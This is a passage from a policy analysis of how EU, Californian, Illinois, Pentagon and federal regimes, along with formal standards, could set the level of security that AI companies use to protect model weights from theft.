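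The Code offers one way to hold companies to the leaders' level of security. Its first commitment requires a state-of-the-art safety framework, and the glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice. METR interprets this as a duty to meet and exceed what other companies do. If Google had SL4 protection in place, the AI Office could use it as evidence against a signatory with a similar model at SL3. The argument would be much weaker if Google had only recommended SL4, since that would not show what Google does in practice. It also depends on the AI Office knowing what security each company has in place. The AI Office can learn this from Model Reports, but competitors and the public cannot.

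### State audits and published promises

State law could make a company's own promises the standard it has to meet. But California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends largely on tips and press reports, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

Whistleblower protection in California extends beyond the employees SB 53 covers. Kodama and Chen point out that an older state statute protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. A network engineer who reports that the company has abandoned the two-person approval in its framework is protected even if their job has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

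Illinois's yearly audits should make enforcement more regular from 2028. An auditor can test a promise such as "two people approve every request for access" by sampling requests and counting the approvals. There is no comparable test for "appropriate safeguards", so the auditor must either accept the company's judgement or use criteria from elsewhere. Very few companies qualify as large frontier developers, and few audit firms have the expertise, so the same firms will probably audit several of them and reuse their checklists. The Code's Appendix 4 is an obvious source for these checklists because it consists of separate controls that an auditor can check one by one. If auditors use it, the Code could shape audits in Illinois even though Illinois law does not mention it. However, a company could object to criteria that are not in its own framework.

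California's lawsuit against OpenAI could let courts influence which regime providers build to. To decide whether OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, a court would need to consider what counts as proper, and it might compare the company's conduct with its published framework or with the practices in the Code. Because the case concerns testing, any such comparison would be only indirectly relevant to the theft of weights.

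### Pentagon contracts and federal override of state laws

Federal contracts could require stronger security than any other regime. The strictest tier of the Pentagon's planned rules should defend against nation-states, and a contractor would in practice have to protect commercial copies of the same weights equally well. The Pentagon appears to be the only customer required by law to set security terms for model weights. But companies cannot build to its rules until it publishes them.

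Congress could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an override.

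The proposals that developers support would keep much of the state approach. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the federal government to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the states' rules into federal law. At about the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. In its own June proposal, Anthropic modelled its definition of catastrophic risk on the one in SB 53.

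A federal law of this kind would probably change little in how companies guard weights. They would still describe their own security, but a federal agency, instead of three attorneys general, would hold them to what they said. A federal law that banned state regulation without replacing it would have a larger effect. California could no longer enforce the promises in OpenAI's combined document, and the Illinois audits would never begin. Neither kind of law would affect the AI Act, so an American company selling in Europe would have even more reason to treat the Code as its main checklist.

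### Formal standards as a tie-breaker

The Code may be temporary. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers can rely on a code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one is presumed to meet the duties it covers.

Such a standard could settle much of what the Code leaves open, including which attackers a provider must expect, when confidential computing is appropriate and how an outsider tests a provider's security measures. A provider that met the standard would have a stronger legal position than a signatory to the Code has now. A company that disliked the Code for political reasons might also find a technical standard easier to accept.

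No harmonised standard on securing general-purpose models appeared to exist in December 2026. The Commission's 2023 request for standards under the Act covered high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, not the most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left its rules underspecified. They chose a code because formal standard-setting could not have filled the gaps within the Act's short timetable. Standards bodies still work slowly, while the leading models and the attacks on them change within months.

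International and American standards could influence all the regimes without replacing the Code, because Model Reports, SB 53 frameworks and the Pentagon's planned rules can all draw on them.

METR's November template shows how a company might address SB 53's requirement on standards. Its list of standards begins with the EU's Act and Code, followed by NIST guidance on model misuse and then TIBER-EU, a European method for simulated attacks on financial firms. For weight security, the template cites RAND's report, which it classes as industry best practice. A company that followed this example would cite European rules in a document that California enforces.

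Other companies and advisers point to more general standards. OpenAI says that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework inform its approach. Advice in the National Law Review recommends aligning SB 53 frameworks with ISO 42001 or with NIST AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. These documents help a company organise its decisions and show that it has a process, but none of them specifies what kinds of thieves a data centre has to keep out. Two companies could therefore follow the same standard and protect their weights very differently.

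The drafts that deal with model weights more directly, from the SL5 Task Force and NIST, are unfinished. Companies would find NIST's easier to adopt because they already use the agency's documents for compliance. But it sets no security levels, so in its present form it would add another list of controls without specifying which attackers they should stop.

A future standard could also lower the level of security that companies aim for. If a European standard required defence only against the Code's minimum outside attacker, a provider that met it could claim the presumption of conformity without defending against a state, and the AI Office would find it harder to ask for more. If the standard instead tied RAND-like security levels to what a model can do, as Google and METR do, the presumption would give companies a reason to build the stronger defences that they have so far mostly only recommended.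 Companies will influence that choice because their engineers are among the few people who know how to write such a standard.
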